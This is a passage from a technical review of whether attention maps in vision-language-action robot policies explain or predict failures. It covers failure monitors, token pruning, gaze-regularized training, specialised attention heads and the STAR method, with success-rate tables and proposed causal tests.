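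In buildings from the training set, the heads detected 44.6% of the runs that went off course, with false alarms in 11.7% of normal runs. In new buildings, the figures were 41.9% and 9.6%. A simple rule that checks whether the robot has stopped moving detected 29.6% in the new buildings, with 5.9% false alarms. Because the rule also raised fewer false alarms, a looser setting might close some of the gap in detection. The method using the heads adds only about 20 milliseconds to a step that takes 584.

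Jeong and colleagues write that the heads capture the "spatiotemporal causality" between images and instructions. Their selection shows that the heads' attention tracks the route and changes when the robot strays. It does not show whether NaVILA needs these three heads to stay on course. Attention knockout could test this by blocking them and counting how often the robot gets lost.

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports a stronger result from a single attention head in layer 12 of a VLA. Over 80 episodes, the head's attention to the target object early in the run separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.93. This means that a randomly chosen success had more attention on the target than a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When attention was measured over the whole episode, the AUC fell to 0.78, which suggests that episode length does not explain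 the result.

Differences between tasks might still explain a link between low attention to the target and failure. Harder tasks may also have targets that are smaller in the image and so receive less attention. Li and colleagues found that in one set of 500 LIBERO episodes, knowing only which of ten tasks the robot was attempting predicted the outcome with an AUC of 0.843. Subtracting each task's average, as OGAM does, is a sensible protection against this.

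### Attention compared with activation probes

In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla compared attention directly with another internal signal. They recorded attention weights and activations from π0.5's action expert while it worked on LIBERO tasks. They summarized the attention over the image tokens, then trained probes on the activations to decode the direction of the next movement and the state of the gripper, and recorded the probes' confidence.

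The direction probe's confidence predicted failure best. Attention summaries also predicted it, and the gripper probes did less well. Yang and Mokalla trained probes on random labels as a control and found that meaningful direction labels were important for the signal. Plausibly, the activations of a policy heading for failure no longer point clearly to one movement. The summaries cover whole episodes, so they may also reflect what happens after the robot has failed. They are therefore better evidence that the signals are related to failure than that they give early warning.

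Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested whether failure in OpenVLA can be predicted before it becomes unavoidable. They based the predictions on a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They restarted the simulator from saved states to estimate when each failing run became unrecoverable. Before that point, the features separated failures from successes with an AUC of 0.71. A sensitive alarm caught 88% of failures in time but also went off in 64% of successful runs. A stricter alarm caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful runs.

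### Why prediction is not explanation

One feature in that experiment predicts failure but may not cause it. Of the 30 runs in which it was most active, 29 failed. Rogers and colleagues found that it is active when the arm stays almost still near the target object. A robot in that state is likely to fail, and the feature may only reflect that the robot is stuck. The researchers call the descriptions of such features "candidate causal explanations", which leaves open whether this feature causes failure.

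Attention can predict failure in the same way, and there are at least three routes by which it could do so without being the cause:

- Something else may change both. If the gripper knocks the bowl behind the stove, the image changes and attention moves. The task fails because the bowl is out of reach, and moving attention back to the bowl would not help.
- Attention may follow the movement. In one OpenVLA episode that OGAM stopped, attention shifted to the plate after four seconds and vanished from the bowl and the drawer. The policy may have attended to the plate because it was already carrying out the wrong task.
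- The choice of task may come earlier in the network. Grant and colleagues could select π0.5's task by adding a vector in an early layer of its vision-language model. An error at that stage could change both the later attention and the action.

Gradient weighting does not rule out any of these. It ties the map to the current action, but an action can depend on the plate because the policy has already chosen the wrong task. A signal can also predict failure without explaining how the policy chose its actions. The arm's commands don't explain that choice, yet they predict failure almost as well as attention does in three of the four policies.

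Conversely, a signal can matter to the outcome without predicting it. The vision-language models that Mann and colleagues tested needed their most attended patches, but the shape of the attention map did not predict whether an answer was correct. In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered that a dog was not wearing a collar, even though its attention was sharply concentrated. Probes on the models' internal activations predicted correctness much better than attention did, with AUCs of 0.956 and 0.971 for two models and 0.738 for PaliGemma. Attention may be needed to collect the visual information, with errors arising in how later layers use it.

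To show that attention contributes to a failure, an experimenter would have to change the attention and keep everything else the same. In a simulator, they could restart a failing run shortly before OGAM's alarm, shifting attention towards the named objects in one copy and by the same amount towards random patches in another. If, over many restarts, only the shift towards the named objects raised the success rate above that of the unaltered run, misplaced attention would be part of the reason for the failure.

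## Policies trained or altered to attend to the right objects

If misplaced attention contributes to failures, moving it to the right objects should make a robot succeed more often. Researchers have tried this by editing trained policies and by training new ones. Most were trying to improve performance, but their results are also evidence about whether attention maps reflect what a policy uses.

### Removing distracting patches

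Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, edit a finished policy while it runs. DTP stands for Distracting Token Pruning. At each step, the method:

1. averages the attention from the prompt's tokens to each image token in a few chosen layers, dims the corners, smooths the result and marks the highest-scoring tokens as important
2. combines the action token's attention to each image token across all layers, giving more weight to layers that attend more to the image
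3. removes any token outside the important region whose attention exceeds τ times the highest value inside it
4. runs the policy again without the removed tokens.

For SpatialVLA, a policy with 256 image tokens, the important region has 109 tokens and τ is 0.5. If the highest value among the important tokens is 0.04, the method removes every unimportant token with a value above 0.02. The important region comes from the policy's own attention, not from object outlines, so it can leave out part of the target.

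The table shows success rates for four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm in SimplerEnv, also called SIMPLER.

| Success rate (%) | Unaltered | DTP | Random unimportant tokens removed | DTP without dimming and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 29.2 | 37.5 | 17.7 | 29.2 |
| Nora | 6.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| UniVLA | 68.7 | 74.0 | 62.5 | 67.7 |

The rates for single tasks are multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 episodes per task and 96 per policy. If so, DTP added eight successes for SpatialVLA and five for each of the other policies. On tasks with a simulated Google robot, the gains were 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. In a retest by Zhao and colleagues, who developed the competing method STAR, DTP raised OpenVLA's average in SimplerEnv from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered GR00T N1.5's from 41.0% to 40.0%. On LIBERO-PRO, it left GR00T's average unchanged and lowered π0.5's by half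 a percentage point.

The last two columns of the table suggest that DTP does something narrower than removing irrelevant objects. Removing random tokens from the unimportant region hurt all three policies, so that region contains things the policies need, unless the random version removed far more tokens than DTP does. Without the dimming and smoothing, SpatialVLA's results on every task were identical to the unaltered policy's, as if the method had removed nothing. That would happen if a bright corner counted as important and set a threshold that no other token reached. Part of DTP's benefit may therefore come from removing artefacts in the corners.

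Li and colleagues also measured how much attention the unaltered policies gave to the unimportant region. All three policies gave it more attention in failed runs than in successful ones, most clearly in the middle of the episode, when the robot begins to grasp. Li and colleagues report p < 0.001 for each policy, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small. They show its size only in a chart. Failure monitors such as the one by Darwish and colleagues use similar differences.

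As with the failure monitors, differences between tasks could explain the link. SpatialVLA succeeds about 80% of the time on the Google robot's tasks and 29% on the WidowX tasks, so a large share of its failures comes from WidowX scenes, where it may attend more to the background for unrelated reasons.

Pruning a token removes its content along with the attention to it, so pruning can't show whether attention to the background causes failures. Suppose an action query gives a lamp a weight of 0.4, a mug 0.3 and everything else 0.3. Pruning the lamp's token raises the mug's weight to 0.5. The robot might then succeed because it gets more information about the mug or because it no longer gets any about the lamp. To test which, an experimenter could leave the lamp's weight at 0.4 and replace its value vector with one from another scene. If the lamp's token is an attention sink with a value vector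 close to zero, any improvement from pruning it probably comes from the extra weight on the mug.

### Training attention to follow human gaze

People tend to look at an object just before they handle it. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use this to train π0. Robot datasets rarely record where people looked, so they used a network that predicts human gaze from video, and converted its predictions into a share of gaze for each image patch. The training loss is

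L = L_action + λ Σⱼ Gⱼ log(Gⱼ/Sⱼ)

where L_action is the usual loss for predicting actions, Gⱼ is patch j's share of the gaze and Sⱼ is its share of the attention. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is zero when they match. Suppose the gaze is 0.8 on a bowl, 0.1 on a plate and 0.1 on a wall. Attention of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 gives a divergence of 0.86, and attention of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives 0.09. Pani and Yang got the best results with λ = 0.001, so this large shift would lower the total loss by less than 0.001.

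Pani and Yang compute the attention in this loss from the instruction, not from the action queries. A projection compresses the whole instruction into one query, which they match with the image tokens' keys in the last layer of the vision-language model. π0 may not use the resulting map to move information. The loss can still affect behaviour, because it changes the image tokens' keys and the layers below, and the action queries depend on both.

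| Success rate (%) | Without gaze | With gaze |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9 | 95.5 |
| LIBERO-Object | 91.7 | 97.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 84.3 | 92.6 |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1 | 77.9 |

As a control, Pani and Yang replaced the gaze with a uniform target, which rewards equal attention to every patch. Success on LIBERO-Spatial fell to 57.1%. When the gaze came from DeepGaze, which uses single frames instead of video, success was 86.3%, almost the same as with no gaze. Most of the improvement on this suite came from two of the ten tasks. In one of them, where the bowl is next to the plate, even the policy trained with the uniform target did better than the ordinary policy (70.7% against 50%), which is a reason for caution about single-task results.

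Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, repeated the experiment with recorded gaze. Twenty people controlled a two-armed robot while watching its camera images on a screen with an eye tracker. Using this gaze to train π0.5 raised its average success on 18 real tasks from 48.1% to 58.6%, with 100 trials per task for each version and an improvement on every task. They compared several attention targets on six of the tasks:

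| Attention target in training | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5 |
| Uniform | 49.5 |
| Centre of the image | 55.5 |
| Predicted gaze | 67.2 |
| Recorded gaze | 73.5 |

The image-centre target is the most useful control because it is concentrated, like gaze, but contains no information about the task. It did worse than no target, so more concentrated attention alone doesn't explain the gains. Pushing attention too strongly towards gaze also reduced success on these tasks, to 38.0% with λ = 10.

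These are the strongest results in favour of steering attention, but they don't show how it helps. An operator's gaze often shows where the next movement will go, so a network that learns to predict gaze gets extra information about the task. That could improve its actions even if steering attention has no benefit of its own. A test would be to train a separate output to predict gaze without steering attention. If success rose just as much, the benefit would come from the extra information rather than from where the network attends.

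When Pani and colleagues moved objects, changed their appearance or added distractors, gaze training raised success by 10.0 percentage points, compared with 11.0 in the familiar set-up, so the gains also don't suggest a special resistance to distraction.

### Giving attention heads fixed jobs

Jia, Yang and colleagues, in *GuidedVLA*, add a second attention branch to the part of π0 that produces actions. The new branch starts as a copy of the original one, and a projection with initial weights of zero merges its output with the original's. The policy therefore behaves as before at the start of training. The new branch has three kinds of specialised head:

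- Object heads have the loss −log m, where m is the share of their attention on the object to grasp or its destination. The loss is 1.39 when m is 0.25 and 0.17 when m is 0.84.
- Skill heads learn to classify the current stage of the task, such as picking or placing.
- Depth heads attend only to features from a separate network that estimates distances.

| Success rate (%) | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin |
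|---|---|---|
| π0 | 68.2 | 77.4 |
| With object heads | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| With skill heads | 72.5 | 85.0 |
| With depth heads | 71.7 | 86.4 |
| With all three | 75.4 | 90.6 |

The skill and depth heads have no target for where to attend in the camera image, yet each raises success nearly as much as the object heads do, so it is hard to attribute the object heads' gain to better-placed attention. The added branch and the extra information in training could account for much of it. But Jia and colleagues found that training all heads on all the objectives at once works less well, so extra supervision alone does not fully explain the gain.

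The appendix to *GuidedVLA* (2026) describes a more direct test. The researchers replaced the object heads' loss with one that pushes m towards a chosen value, and trained versions with targets of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with altered object layouts, success rose steadily with the target, from 61.3% to 74.6%. However, unmodified π0 scores 69.6% on these tasks with m at about 0.27, eight points more than the version trained towards 0.25. More than half of the rise across the four versions therefore only makes up for that gap.

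### More reliance on the object, same attention map

STAR, by Zhao and colleagues, has the opposite design. It leaves attention alone and changes what happens to the information afterwards. Because information about the target object seemed to fade in π0.5's late layers, STAR carries part of the earlier layers' output forward. In the last six layers of the action expert, it replaces each layer's update Δhᵏ with a running average

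mᵏ = βmᵏ⁻¹ + (1 − β)Δhᵏ

where β varies between 0.25 and 0.55. It is higher when the arm moves steadily and lower when the arm turns or changes speed. The method needs no retraining.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether π0.5 depended more on the target. They again painted over the target and measured the change in the last layer's vectors. This time they used two controls, painting over either the same number of scattered pixels or a background rectangle of about the same area. The second column below gives the larger of the two control effects, calculated from their reported ratios.

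| Relative change in the last layer | Target hidden | Control region hidden | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.056 | 0.031 | 1.81 |
| π0.5 with STAR | 0.087 | 0.044 | 1.98 |

STAR made the vectors more sensitive to both kinds of change, with a somewhat larger increase for the loss of the target. A gradient-based measure, the share of the action's sensitivity to small pixel changes that falls on the target, also rose in all five LIBERO-PRO test sets. However, like GRAF-VLA's score, this measure does not capture changes in the action's direction.

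The attention maps from layers 13, 16 and 18 looked much the same with and without STAR, and the share of attention on the target stayed close to its original value across the layers. Someone comparing the maps would have concluded that STAR had not changed how π0.5 used the object.

STAR changes only how later layers use the information that attention has already collected, so two policies can attend to a mug equally but rely on it to different degrees.

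Greater reliance on the object did not always bring more success. STAR raised π0.5's average success rate on LIBERO-PRO from 48.2% to 50.1%, almost entirely because of the tasks with altered goals, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. When objects changed places, success fell from 9.2% to 7.2%, even though the gradient measure rose there too. On a real robot, STAR succeeded in 19 of 40 trials and the unaltered policy in 17.

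### When the map was part of the training target

More policies are likely to be trained to attend to the right objects. *Sight* (2026), for example, includes attention alignment in training and cites another method, AFP, that adds it in a later training phase. Attention maps from such policies will tend to look neat, so it is unclear how much evidence a neat map provides.

Training an ordinary policy doesn't directly reward attention on the mug, so an attention map that is bright over the mug is at least weak evidence that the policy uses it. Suppose the map is bright there for 80% of policies that rely on the mug and 40% of policies that don't. Seeing such a map then doubles the odds that a policy relies on the mug. If developers train attention towards the mug and the figures rise to 98% and 95%, the same map raises the odds by only about 3%, because it would probably be bright there whether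 or not the policy relied on the mug.

Training can reduce a loss on attention without changing what the policy relies on. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained text classifiers to have very different attention from the original models while making nearly the same predictions. The losses for robots pull attention towards a target instead of away from one, but they don't prevent the network from using other information either. In GuidedVLA, the original attention branch still runs alongside the object heads, so the policy could use the background through that branch while a map of the object heads showed little attention to it.

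After gaze training, the ten most attended patches held 51% of the predicted gaze, up from 19%. In GuidedVLA, the share of attention on the object region rose from 8.1% to 84.0%. Both increases show that the training moved attention as intended. Pani and Yang also present the maps as "enhancing trust in robotic systems", but that claim would require evidence that the policy uses the highlighted regions.

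A masking test could show whether the attention loss makes a policy rely more on the target. The experimenter would test policies trained with and without the loss, hiding the target in one set of episodes and an equally large piece of background in another. If the loss increased reliance on the target, the performance drop from hiding the target, relative to the drop from hiding the background, should be larger for the policy trained with the loss.

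Neither gaze study reports such a test, nor does the main text of GuidedVLA. Zhao and colleagues ran a masking test with matched controls, but they used a policy without attention training and measured internal vectors rather than success. Li and colleagues removed tokens, including random ones, and counted successes over whole episodes, but they did not specifically remove the target.

Pani and Yang blanked out one whole camera. Success on LIBERO-Spatial fell by 29.6 percentage points without gaze training and by 31.2 with it, but this test can't show which part of the view mattered. In an experiment that comes closer to showing this, they trained a policy on images that were sharp around the predicted gaze and less detailed elsewhere. It succeeded 78.5% of the time, compared with 85.9% for the ordinary policy. Detail in places where people don't look apparently helps the robot, and a map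 trained to match human gaze would tend to leave those places dark.
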